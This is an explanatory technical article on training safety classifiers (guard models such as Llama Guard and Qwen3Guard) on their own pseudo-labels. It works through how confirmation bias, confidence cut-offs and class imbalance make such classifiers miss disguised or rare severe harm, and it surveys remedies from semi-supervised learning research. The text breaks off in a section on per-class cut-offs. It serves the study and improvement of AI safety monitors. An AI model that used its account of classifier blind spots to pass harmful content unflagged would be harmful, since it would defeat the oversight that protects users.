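# Self-reinforcing errors when safety classifiers are trained on their own pseudo-labels

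## How a safety classifier comes to train on its own labels

A safety classifier is a model that sorts text or actions into harmful and safe. Developers use it to check what a user sends to an AI system, what the system answers, or what an automated agent is about to do, and other software blocks or reports whatever it flags. Engineers also call these models guardrails or guard models. Some are language models. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, takes a written list of hazards along with the text and returns "safe" or "unsafe" plus the hazards that apply. Others are small networks that return only a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the score at which a text counts as harmful.

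Safety classifiers learn from labelled examples. The most trusted labels come from people who read and judge each text, but there are rarely enough of these, so developers use models to do much of the labelling. In self-training, the classifier labels new text itself and then trains on those labels, so an early mistake can become a training example. The surrounding data sometimes correct the mistake, but further training can also reinforce it, which matters most for the rare, severe cases that justified building the classifier.

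### Why human labels are scarce

The most obvious reason to train a safety classifier on its own labels is that human annotation is expensive. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea, 2025) describes annotation as slow, costly and prone to error, partly because judgments of harm are subjective. The work can also be unpleasant, since annotators have to read threats and abuse. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) lists annotator wellbeing among the requirements for its labelling process.

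The rarity of harmful text is harder to solve by spending more money. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An annotator reading messages at random would need to read about two million to find a thousand with signs of suicidal thinking, and about ten million to find a thousand with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Developers therefore search for harmful text with keywords or an existing classifier, or they generate it, and the labelled set tends to miss harm that doesn't resemble what they searched for.

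Expert labels don't settle every case either. When clinicians graded ChatGPT's responses in such conversations as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about safety labels, because the clinicians graded the model's responses and not users' messages, but it suggests that even expensive expert labels contain noise.

### Labels from models

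Models now label more training data than people could. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety classifiers that the Qwen team at Alibaba trained on more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and some synthetic. For the unlabelled part, the team had several of its own Qwen language models suggest labels, then combined these by vote, using a small set of human-labelled examples as the reference. The combined labels had an F1 score above 0.9 on that human-labelled set. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when harmful text goes unflagged or safe text is flagged. The team then split the data in two, trained models on each half and used them to relabel the other half. When those models disagreed about an example, the team gave it a third label, "controversial".

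In the same report, a training set with twice the proportion of safe examples produced a more permissive classifier than one with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. The more permissive classifier moved some borderline test cases from unsafe to safe. When harmful text is mislabelled as safe, it adds an incorrect example and also shifts the training mix in that direction.

Using a single labeller takes less compute. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train classifiers small enough to run without a graphics processor. The researchers had Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, label roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets in about 7.9 hours, then trained the small models to reproduce its labels. Two of the datasets contain only harmful prompts, which made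 it easy to see that Llama Guard had wrongly marked about 240 of them safe. The researchers corrected around 150 of these labels using a second model and the datasets' original categories, and dropped the other 90 prompts. They also added a missing label to 1,711 synthetic records of personal data. They kept Llama Guard's labels as the training targets for almost everything else.

*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025), which describes a commercial guardrail, shows most clearly how far a model can shift a dataset. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to review the labels of public datasets, and its labels differed from the originals in about 21% of cases. In the text data, 9,738 labels changed from harmful to safe and only 341 changed the other way. The researchers attribute this to false alarms in the original labels, many of them based on keywords, and their manual audits support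 that explanation. But they checked only a sample of the model's changes, and each wrong change from harmful to safe added harmful text to the training data labelled as safe. They were more careful with images and kept every original harmful label, regardless of Gemini's output.

Other pipelines never recheck safe labels. For *GLiGuard* (2026), GPT-4.1 assigned harm categories only to examples already marked unsafe, and the rest became "benign" by default. Developers also reuse model-made labels from other projects. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, had GPT-4o-mini mark the words that make a prompt safe or unsafe. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained a later guardrail on those marks and used another trained model as teacher. Some developers acknowledge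 that such labels need care. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), a paper from Apple, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues call the initial labels on their generated examples "weak" and clean the data before training.

### The self-training loop

A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigns and that is then used as a training target as if it were true. The model that assigns the label is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. In most of the examples above, the teacher and student are different models, but in self-training they are successive versions of the same classifier. Self-training works as follows.

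1. People label a small set of examples, the seed labels, and the developer trains a first classifier on them.
2. The classifier labels a much larger pool of unlabelled examples.
3. The developer keeps some of these pseudo-labels, usually those whose score reaches a confidence cut-off.
4. The developer trains a new classifier on the seed labels and the kept pseudo-labels together.
5. The new classifier labels what remains of the pool, and the cycle repeats until the pool is empty or no remaining example reaches the cut-off.

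Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, a survey of the method, write the training objective in step 4 as a sum:

average loss on seed labels + γ × average loss on pseudo-labels + λ‖h‖²

The loss measures how far the classifier's output is from the label. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes needlessly complicated classifiers *h*, and γ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. The formula treats correct and wrong pseudo-labels the same way.

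Step 3, selecting pseudo-labels by confidence, is the most important step. According to the survey, if the developer kept every pseudo-label at once, the new classifier would perform just like the old one, because it would only be learning to copy it. Selecting by confidence assumes that most mistakes lie near the boundary between the classes, where scores are middling. The survey also warns that a very high cut-off relies heavily on the classifier's scores, which may be biased if the classifier was trained on few labels.

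The term "self-training" is used in different ways. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026), for example, applies it to labels from "a teacher model or the current model". The source of the labels makes a considerable difference to what happens to errors. A separate teacher also makes systematic errors, which the student can inherit, but the student starts with its own predictions and its mistakes do not alter the teacher. A classifier that labels its own data is trained on the predictions it already makes. If it scores a disguised threat as safe, the pseudo-label is "safe", and training on that label can only make it more confident in the error, an effect known as confirmation bias. Qwen3Guard falls in between, because its labellers came from the same model family as the classifiers and the relabelling models were trained on the other half of the same data.

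Developers can also use a classifier to choose examples for people to label, in which case the labels don't come from the classifier. IBM ran an early version of its guard model, *Granite Guardian* (2024), over new data to find the examples the model had most trouble with, and sent those to human annotators.

The idea of a machine that learns from its own output predates these systems. *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern. The machine converges on the best possible detector if a teacher supplies the right answers, but not if it learns from its own output. Scudder found that it still does almost as well without the teacher in any practical case.

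Thirty years later, *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used the loop to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. For "plant", which occurred 7,538 times in the text, Yarowsky labelled only the 82 occurrences near "life" as the living kind and the 106 near "manufacturing" as the factory kind. A classifier trained on these labels learned further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment", labelled the occurrences it was confident about, and trained again until nothing changed. Accuracy exceeded 96% across the words tested. Hand-labelling the 37,232 examples in the study's data had taken three years. Yarowsky called the procedure self-correcting, arguing that a few misleading initial labels do no lasting harm if most of the initial labels point to a coherent set of clues.

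*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) gave the method its present form for neural networks. The network labels each unlabelled example with the class to which it currently assigns the highest probability, and recomputes these labels at every update. The weight on these labels starts at zero and rises slowly, so that early guesses do not outweigh the real labels. On a standard set of handwritten digits, with 600 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, the error rate fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. However, Lee's labelled set held equal numbers of each digit, and the labelled data for a safety classifier is not balanced in this way. Dinută and colleagues have since applied later versions of the method to harmful prompts, starting from 200 or 2,000 labelled examples.

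### What counts as a good classifier

A hypothetical example shows which errors the loop can pass on. A developer has 100,000 transcripts of conversations with an AI system, of which 1,000 are harmful. In 700 of these, the harm is overt, such as a direct request for help with a crime. In 250, it is disguised. OpenAI describes real signals of this kind as subtle, spread over several messages or buried in ordinary conversation. The remaining 50 involve rare, severe harm that is unlike most of what the seed labels cover and dangerous to miss. The first classifier, trained on the seed labels, gives these results.

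| True content | Transcripts | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt harm | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Disguised harm | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Rare and severe harm | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Safe | 99,000 | 495 | 98,505 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,230 | 98,770 |

Recall, the share of truly harmful cases that the classifier flags, is 735 out of 1,000, or 73.5%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, is 735 out of 1,230, or about 60%. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 99.24%, only slightly above the 99% that a classifier would get by never flagging anything.

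The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly harmful, which strongly affects precision. It is 1% here. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, it had a recall of 73.6%, close to the invented classifier's, and a precision of 99.3%, but 91% of their test prompts were harmful. With the same recall and false alarm rate, a base rate of 1% would reduce precision to about 13%. Precision on ordinary traffic would probably be higher than that, because the researchers chose many of their harmless prompts to look harmful. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and concludes that useful recall requires accepting some false positives.

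A classifier is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the transcripts it gives a 90% chance of being harmful should be harmful. Calibration matters because self-training uses these probabilities to select examples, but it holds on average over a group and can hide large errors on individual transcripts. Of the 98,770 transcripts labelled safe, 265 (0.27%) are harmful. A classifier that gave each transcript in this group a 0.27% chance of being harmful would be perfectly calibrated on the group, even though it gave 45 severe cases a 99.7% chance of being safe.

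The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A false alarm blocks a legitimate request or takes up a reviewer's time, and it tends to be noticed because the user complains or the reviewer sees the transcript. Too many false alarms can make a classifier unusable. A missed severe case may end in injury or death, and nothing prompts anyone to look at it. In the example there are 495 false alarms and 45 missed severe cases, so the severe misses are worse in total if each one is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would put the ratio that low for a suicide or a planned attack, but accuracy counts both kinds of error equally.

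Suppose the developer now keeps all 100,000 labels for the next round. Of the 50 severe cases, 45 are labeled "safe", so for that kind of harm the next classifier gets nine examples marked safe for every one marked harmful. The "safe" labels look clean despite these errors because almost none of them are wrong, whereas about 40% of the "harmful" labels are.

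## How a classifier reinforces its own mistakes

In the example above, 45 of the 50 rare and severe cases entered the next round of training with the label "safe". Following one harmful transcript through one training step is the easiest way to see the effect of such a label.

### One training step

Just before it gives a score, the classifier computes a number called the logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. It then converts the logit *z* into a score *p* between 0 and 1:

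p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of about −0.85 gives a score of 0.30. In training, the target *t* is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is very simple:

gradient = p − t

Training moves the logit against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the score and a negative gradient raises it.

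Suppose the transcript is harmful but the classifier gives it a score of 0.30. A hard pseudo-label rounds that score to the nearer class, "safe". A soft pseudo-label keeps 0.30 as the target.

| Label | Target | Gradient | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label, "harmful" | 1 | −0.70 | Rises |
| Hard pseudo-label, "safe" | 0 | +0.30 | Falls |
| Soft pseudo-label | 0.30 | 0 | None |

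If each step moves the logit by exactly the gradient, the hard label lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.24, then to 0.20, and to about 0.08 after ten steps. The classifier gets no new information about the transcript during these steps. It becomes more certain only because rounding always picks the side of 0.5 that the score is already on. Hard labels reinforce correct predictions in the same way. A harmful transcript with a score of 0.70 gets the hard label "harmful", and its score goes up.

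A soft label holds the score near its earlier value without pushing it toward 0 or 1. Training programs often store soft labels and update them only occasionally. If human-labelled examples have raised the transcript's score to 0.40 since the last update, the stored label of 0.30 gives a gradient of +0.10 and pulls the score back down.

To correct the mistake, the classifier needs information that its own score for this transcript doesn't contain. That information can come from a human label, another model, or an altered version of the text. It can also come from similar transcripts, because training on one transcript changes the scores of others.

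Even correct pseudo-labels may barely improve the classifier. If it gives a harmful transcript a score of 0.97, the label "harmful" produces a gradient of only −0.03. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) describes this problem in a cloud-photograph classifier that kept only pseudo-labels with at least 95% confidence. Those labels were highly accurate, but most belonged to photographs the model already classified confidently, and they brought little improvement.

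The formula also shows that a wrong prediction isn't permanent. At a score of 0.05, a "safe" label pushes the logit down by 0.05, while a "harmful" label pushes it up by 0.95, or 19 times as hard. But harmful cases that the classifier scores as safe may have very few "harmful" labels. Of the 50 severe cases in the example, 45 are labeled "safe" and 5 "harmful". If the classifier can't tell these cases apart and gives them all the same score, that score settles at 0.10, where the two groups of labels push equally hard (45 × 0.10 = 5 × 0.90).

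### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) applied the term "confirmation bias" to a network that generates its own training targets. They warned that the network stops learning new information if these targets count for too much, and they proposed improving the targets. In their method, Mean Teacher, a teacher network generates the targets for a student network. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's recent weights, so the teacher changes more slowly and is usually more accurate. On photographs of house numbers with 250 labels, the error rate was 27.77% with the labelled images alone, 9.69% when the network served as its own teacher, and 4.35% with the averaged teacher.

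Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with human labels for only 500 or 4,000 of the photographs. Each network trained on the labelled photographs for ten passes, then assigned soft labels to the rest and updated them after every further pass.

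With 500 labels, this simple version had an error rate of 52.44%. A network trained on only the 500 labelled photographs had an error rate of about 44%, so the pseudo-labels seem to have increased the error, although the two figures come from different test images and slightly different training settings. Arazo and colleagues also found that the network's certainty about the photographs it got wrong rose sharply during training.

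This happened even though they used soft labels, which they had found to work better than hard ones. It may be partly because they penalized undecided predictions to keep training from stalling. In a two-class classifier, that penalty would lower the score of the transcript at 0.30 about a quarter as strongly as a hard "safe" label would.

They tested two remedies. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two examples. For a random share δ between 0 and 1, the blended input and label are

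x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂  and  y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂

An equal blend of an example that humans labelled harmful and one with a soft label of 0.30 would have a target of 0.65. Blending discourages extreme scores and gives the network inputs whose labels are not just its own predictions for them. Words can't be averaged the way pixels can, so a text classifier would have to blend its internal representations of the texts.

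The other remedy was to put at least 16 human-labelled photographs in every batch of 100. A batch is the group of examples used for one training step. Without this rule, when only 500 photographs had human labels, each batch contained about one of them, and the pseudo-labels dominated the loss because they were so numerous.

| Training method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
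| Pseudo-labels, no remedy | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 human labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 labels, mixup and a minimum number of human labels per batch worked much better together than either did alone. Raising the minimum did not always help. With mixup and at least 64 human labels per batch, the error rose to 19.40%, perhaps because the network saw the same 500 photographs too often. The two remedies were also tested on "two moons", a toy problem with 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents and four labelled points in each. Simple pseudo-labelling drew a straight line through both crescents, while the two remedies together produced a boundary that followed their shape much better.

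The remedies did not work for every network. With 500 labels, a different architecture still had a 29.50% error rate, because it fitted the wrong pseudo-labels and failed to learn the human ones properly. Adding dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and more varied image alterations reduced the error rate to 10.94%. With 250 labels, it was about 25% even with both changes.

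The method also assumed that the classes were equally common. To stop the network from putting every example in one class, it included a penalty that pushed the average prediction towards equal shares. In a safety classifier with two classes, this penalty would push the average score towards 50% harmful, even though the true base rate might be 1%. A developer who knew the true base rate could use it as the target instead.

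### Why very small numbers of labels are so much worse

Confirmation bias grows abruptly rather than steadily as labels become scarcer. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) ran a pseudo-labelling method called FlexMatch on the two moons dataset with 20, 10, 5 and 2 labels per class. The final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 20, 10 and 5 labels, but far less accurate with 2. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell just as abruptly, from about 95% with 40 labels in total to about 59% with 10.

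The researchers traced the drop to the start of training. On the two moons dataset, the method corrected few of its wrong labels after the first 25 of 200 training steps. They then added better labels, made by grouping nearby points, for five passes at different stages of training. These labels helped most at the very beginning, before the network had fitted many mistakes. With 10 labels on CIFAR-10, choosing typical examples from different groups of photographs to label raised accuracy from 58% to 77%, and better starting labels raised it further to 83%.

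For a safety classifier, the number of labels for each kind of harm probably matters most. If severe cases make up 0.05% of transcripts, as in the earlier example, a random seed set of 2,000 transcripts would contain one on average. The classifier could have plenty of labels for overt harm and still have too few labels for severe harm for self-training to work. The comparison isn't exact, because different harms share the label "harmful" and the classifier may learn something about one from another.

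Having many classes also makes the problem worse. In *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on bird photographs, 15% of which were labelled. As they increased the number of species from 10 to 200, the pseudo-labels and the classifier both became less accurate. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy with hard labels, which forces a boundary between the classes even where the labels are false. Safety classifiers that sort text into many hazard categories may have the same problem.

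### Testing the teacher's labels on human-labelled data

In ordinary self-training, the teacher gets no feedback when its labels harm the student. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes a Google method of the same name that adds this feedback. Each round has three steps.

1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled examples.
2. The student takes one training step on those labels.
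3. The developer's program measures the student's loss on a batch of human-labelled examples and uses the result to update the teacher.

The program doesn't need to run the student twice to see whether a label helped. It compares the gradient from the pseudo-labels with the gradient from the human labels. If they point the same way, the teacher becomes more likely to give those pseudo-labels again, and if they point in opposite directions, it becomes less likely to. For a simple classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the text's features, the feedback from one human-labelled example (1) on one pseudo-labelled example (2) is

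feedback = step size × (p₁ − t₁) × (p₂ − t₂) × similarity of the two texts

Suppose the teacher gives the label "safe" to the harmful transcript that the student scores at 0.30. If the human-labelled batch contains a similar harmful transcript that the student also scores at 0.30, the two middle factors are −0.70 and +0.30. Their product is −0.21, so the teacher becomes less likely to repeat the mistake.

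If the batch contains no similar transcript, the feedback is close to zero. If the harm is disguised as ordinary conversation, the most similar human-labelled examples may be safe. A safe transcript with a score of 0.10 gives a product of +0.03, which rewards the wrong label. Seven such transcripts would cancel the correction from the harmful transcript if all were equally similar. At a base rate of 1%, a random batch contains, on average, 99 safe transcripts for every harmful one.

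On a version of the two moons dataset with 2,000 points and six labels, ordinary pseudo-labelling typically misclassified half of the points, including some of the labelled ones, while Meta Pseudo Labels found the right boundary much more often. With 4,000 labels on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, it reached 96.11% accuracy, above the 94.92% of a network trained conventionally on all the labels. It also set a record of 90.2% on the much larger ImageNet. These results don't come from the feedback alone, because the teacher also trained on the human labels and on altered versions of the images.

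Pham and colleagues found no significant difference between hard and soft labels in their smaller experiments, which seems to contradict Arazo and colleagues. This is probably because Pham and colleagues drew each hard label at random from the teacher's probabilities instead of rounding them. If the teacher and student both give a transcript a 0.30 probability of being harmful, it gets the label "safe" 70% of the time and "harmful" 30% of the time. The average gradient is 0.70 × 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.70 = 0, the same as with a soft label, so the sharpening comes from always choosing the more likely class.

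### Separating the labeller from the learner

In *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) examined how self-training affects individual classes. They applied FixMatch, a widely used method, to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using four labeled examples per class. Accuracy rose from 60% to 80% on some classes but fell from 15% to zero on others. Average accuracy improved, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop in those other classes.

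One method divides the network into a shared part that turns an image into features and two small heads that turn features into predictions. One head trains only on human labels and produces the pseudo-labels. The other trains only on those pseudo-labels, and the developer discards it after training. Wrong pseudo-labels can still distort the shared features, but the head that produced them no longer trains on them.

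The second part of the method is to search for the worst head that self-training might produce, meaning one that classifies every human-labelled example correctly but whose predictions differ from as many current pseudo-labels as possible. Training then changes the features until even this head makes few mistakes on the unlabelled images.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the 20 worst classes |
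|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 53.1% | 1.0% |
| Separate heads | 60.6% | 28.5% |
| Separate heads and worst-case training | 70.4% | 34.5% |

Separating the heads accounts for most of the gain on the worst classes. Two heads that supplied labels to each other reached an average of only 53.4%, so having two heads is not enough. Adding the full method (separate heads and worst-case training) to Mean Teacher raised its accuracy from 56.0% to 62.7%, which suggests that averaging the teacher's weights does not remove all of the bias.

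However, the method has two weaknesses when harms are rare. The labelling head can learn only what the human labels cover, and Chen and colleagues gave it four examples of every class. The worst-case training has no true labels for the unlabelled data, so it counts disagreement with the current pseudo-labels as a mistake. If a disguised threat is already pseudo-labelled "safe", this training moves its features further into the safe region.

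### Results since 2025

More recent work suggests that developers must both correct labels and choose carefully which corrected labels to use. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pseudo-labels that a confidence cut-off rejects. With one human label per class on CIFAR-100, they selected promising rejected images and returned them to training with their original pseudo-labels. Accuracy fell with all three methods they tried, in one case from 60.45% to 55.49%.

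They then trained a small network to correct the rejected labels, using feedback much like that in Meta Pseudo Labels. In a single run with 200 human labels, correcting every rejected label gave 71.96% accuracy, slightly below the 72.41% without corrections. When the small network also learned to predict which corrections would help, and training used only those, accuracy rose to 77.50%. Across five methods and six settings, the average gain was about 1.5 percentage points.

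This system takes its feedback from human-labelled images and from images with high-confidence pseudo-labels, which it treats as reliable. If a safety classifier trained this way confidently scored a severe case as safe, that mistaken label would become part of the feedback used to judge corrections to other labels.

The same loop appears when language models train on their own answers, with rewards in place of targets. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a method in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training then rewards the responses that agree with it. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the wrong answer becomes even more common, and pseudo-labels are wrong much more often on hard questions. The paper proposes giving more weight to answers that pass an outside check.

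*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of collapse when a model trains on its own pseudo-labels. The researchers could obtain only a limited number of true answers, so they used them to replace the wrong pseudo-labels whose correction would change the training signal most. This prevented the collapse, while other ways of choosing examples did not. Performance still improved strongly when they trained on those true answers alone, without any pseudo-labels.

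## Confidence cut-offs and rare harmful cases

Because about 40% of the "harmful" labels in the example are wrong, a developer would probably apply a confidence cut-off instead of keeping all 100,000 labels. The cut-off makes the remaining labels more accurate but removes a much larger share of the "harmful" labels than of the "safe" ones.

### The FixMatch loss

Many recent methods build on FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, developed for images. The network first sees a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled image, for example one that is flipped or shifted. If it gives some class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes a hard pseudo-label. The network then trains to predict the same class from a heavily distorted copy. For a batch of unlabelled images, the loss is

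unlabelled loss = (1 / μB) × Σ 1(max(q) ≥ τ) × H(q̂, p)

- *B* is the number of human-labelled images in the batch and μ is the number of unlabelled images for each labelled one. Sohn and colleagues used 64 and 7, so μB is 448.
- *q* is the list of class probabilities for the slightly altered copy, max(*q*) is the highest of them, and τ is the cut-off.
- 1(…) equals 1 if the image reaches the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't, so images below the cut-off add nothing to the loss.
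- *q̂* is the hard pseudo-label, *p* is the prediction for the distorted copy, and *H* is the cross-entropy between them.

The total loss is the ordinary loss on the human-labelled images plus the pseudo-label loss. FixMatch divides the summed pseudo-label loss by all 448 unlabelled images, not just those that pass the cut-off. Few images pass early in training, so pseudo-labels have little influence at first and gain more as the network becomes confident. The distortion is essential, because when Sohn and colleagues used slight alterations for both copies, accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

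They also varied the cut-off, using 250 human labels. The error rate was lowest at 0.95, hardly changed at 0.97 or 0.99, and rose by more than 1.5 percentage points with a low cut-off. They concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than the quantity. However, the classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so a strict cut-off still leaves plenty of images in each. Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, notes that cut-offs work in practice but that their theoretical justification is heuristic.

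### Why harmful cases fail the cut-off first

If 1% of transcripts are harmful, the odds that a random transcript is safe are 99 to 1. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so a calibrated classifier gives a transcript 0.95 for "harmful" only if its features are about 1,900 times as common in harmful transcripts as in safe ones (19 × 99 = 1,881). A transcript with no informative features scores 0.99 for "safe", and one whose features are five times as common in harmful transcripts as in safe ones still reaches 0.95 for "safe" (99 ÷ 19 ≈ 5.2).

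Suppose the cut-off keeps 300 "harmful" labels, all of them correct, and 90,000 "safe" labels, divided as follows.

| True content | Transcripts | Kept as "harmful" | Kept as "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt harm | 700 | 285 | 20 |
| Disguised harm | 250 | 14 | 110 |
| Rare and severe harm | 50 | 1 | 40 |
| Safe | 99,000 | 0 | 89,830 |
| Total | 100,000 | 300 | 90,000 |

About 1 in 300 of the kept labels is "harmful", although 1 in 100 transcripts is harmful. A FixMatch batch of 448 transcripts would contain about 400 "safe" pseudo-labels and one "harmful" pseudo-label. The kept labels are 99.8% correct, compared with 99.24% before, so a developer who checked only their accuracy would see an improvement. But for severe cases, there are now 40 "safe" labels for every "harmful" one, up from nine. If the classifier can't distinguish these cases from each other, their score settles at about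 0.02 instead of 0.10.

*Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* checks for this kind of skew by comparing each class's share of the accepted labels with its share of the unlabelled pool. It also reports the fraction of each true class that passes the cut-off. This fraction could be misleading here, because 41 of the 50 severe cases pass, but 40 of those have the wrong label. Both figures require true labels, so a developer would need people to label a sample of the pool.

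Pseudo-labels can be skewed even when classes are equally common. *FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses two such classes whose examples follow bell curves. If one class is more varied than the other, the two receive unequal numbers of pseudo-labels, and a higher cut-off increases the imbalance. Harmful and safe text may well differ in how varied they are.

Training a network to give similar answers for altered copies of an input can harm a rare class even without a confidence cut-off. Hyun, Jeong and Kwak (2020), in *Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed this on toy datasets in which one class was five times as common as another. This training tends to move the boundary between classes into regions with few examples. A rare class has few examples everywhere, so the boundary can run through the middle of it. The problem was smaller with Mean Teacher because its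 targets change slowly. Hyun and colleagues reduced it further by giving less weight to the part of the loss that penalizes differing answers when the network predicts a rare class.

### Evidence from imbalanced image data

Researchers usually measure skew with the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. In *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 150. The pseudo-labels from MixMatch, a method that averages predictions over several altered copies of an image, had a ratio of 1,046. Networks trained with pseudo-labels were often less accurate on the rare classes than a network trained only on the human labels.

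*CReST* (Wei, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) studied FixMatch on classes ranging in size from 5,000 images to 50, with human labels for 10% of the images. Recall was 98.5% on the largest class and 8.4% on the smallest. The network rarely predicted the smallest class, but 97.7% of those predictions were correct.

That precision figure comes from a test set with equally common classes, so, as with Llama Guard 3, it would be lower at a realistic base rate. If only 1% of the images belonged to the rare class, precision would be about 79% at the same recall and false alarm rate. This estimate is rough because the network made only about two false alarms for that class.

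### Keeping more of the rare class

Wei and colleagues used this high precision to correct the skew. Their method, CReST, is self-training with a different rule for choosing pseudo-labels. It ranks the *L* classes from largest to smallest in the human-labelled data and keeps this share of the pseudo-labels for the class ranked *l*:

share kept = (N₍L+1−l₎ / N₁)^α

N₁ is the size of the largest class, and N₍L+1−l₎ is the size of the l-th smallest. With a ratio of 100 and α = 1/3, CReST keeps every pseudo-label for the smallest class and the most confident 22% for the largest. A variant, CReST+, also shifts the network's predictions towards equal class sizes, more strongly in later rounds. The recall figures below come from a separate set of runs.

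| Method | Largest class | Second smallest | Smallest | Average of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 98.7% | 8.9% | 7.2% | 64.9% |
| CReST | 97.7% | 47.0% | 47.9% | 75.0% |
| CReST+ | 93.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% | 79.6% |

Repeated training brought no improvement with α set to 0, which keeps every pseudo-label. With α set to 1, it eventually skewed the network the other way. After the tenth round, recall on the smallest class rose from 55.0% to 71.1%, but it fell sharply on seven of the other nine classes, and average accuracy dropped by 3 points.

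CReST works only if the rare-class labels are precise. In the running example, it would keep all 1,230 "harmful" labels and about 21,000 of the "safe" ones. But 495 of the "harmful" labels are on safe transcripts. If many of these are crime fiction or questions about computer security, the next classifier would learn to flag such texts more confidently, and CReST would treat those flags as reliable too.

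CReST also assumes that the human-labelled data has roughly the same class proportions as the unlabelled pool. Developers often search for harmful text to label, so half of their seed labels may be "harmful". In that case the formula gives a share of 1 for both classes, and CReST becomes ordinary self-training.

### Changing labels to match the base rate

Kim and colleagues' method, DARP, changes the pseudo-labels instead of choosing among them. It starts from soft labels and finds the smallest overall change that makes the total for each class match the true class size. It gives confident labels more weight, so it changes them least. Before making these changes, it sets small probabilities to zero, keeping a class's probability only for the examples that score highest for that class. DARP would probably set a severe case's "harmful" score of 0.003 to zero, and could then no longer correct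 that label.

DARP needs to know the true class sizes. If the developer can't take them from the labelled data, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating them from the classifier's error rates. With two classes, their method amounts to

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the running example, this gives (1.23% − 0.5%) / (73.5% − 0.5%) = 1%, which is correct. However, the researchers measured the error rates on ten labelled images per class. Ten safe transcripts would usually produce no false alarms, so the estimate would rise to about 1.7%. DARP would then move far too many transcripts towards "harmful".

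*Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) also uses known class proportions, but adds them to the loss, which penalizes the network when its average prediction over a batch departs from them. According to *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025), when methods adjust predictions using an estimated class distribution, the quality of their pseudo-labels depends heavily on that estimate.

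### A separate cut-off for each class

A developer can also give each class its own cut-off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, count how many pseudo-labels of each class exceed a fixed cut-off, usually 0.95. In its simplest form, the rule is

cut-off for a class = 0.95 × (count for that class / highest count for any class)

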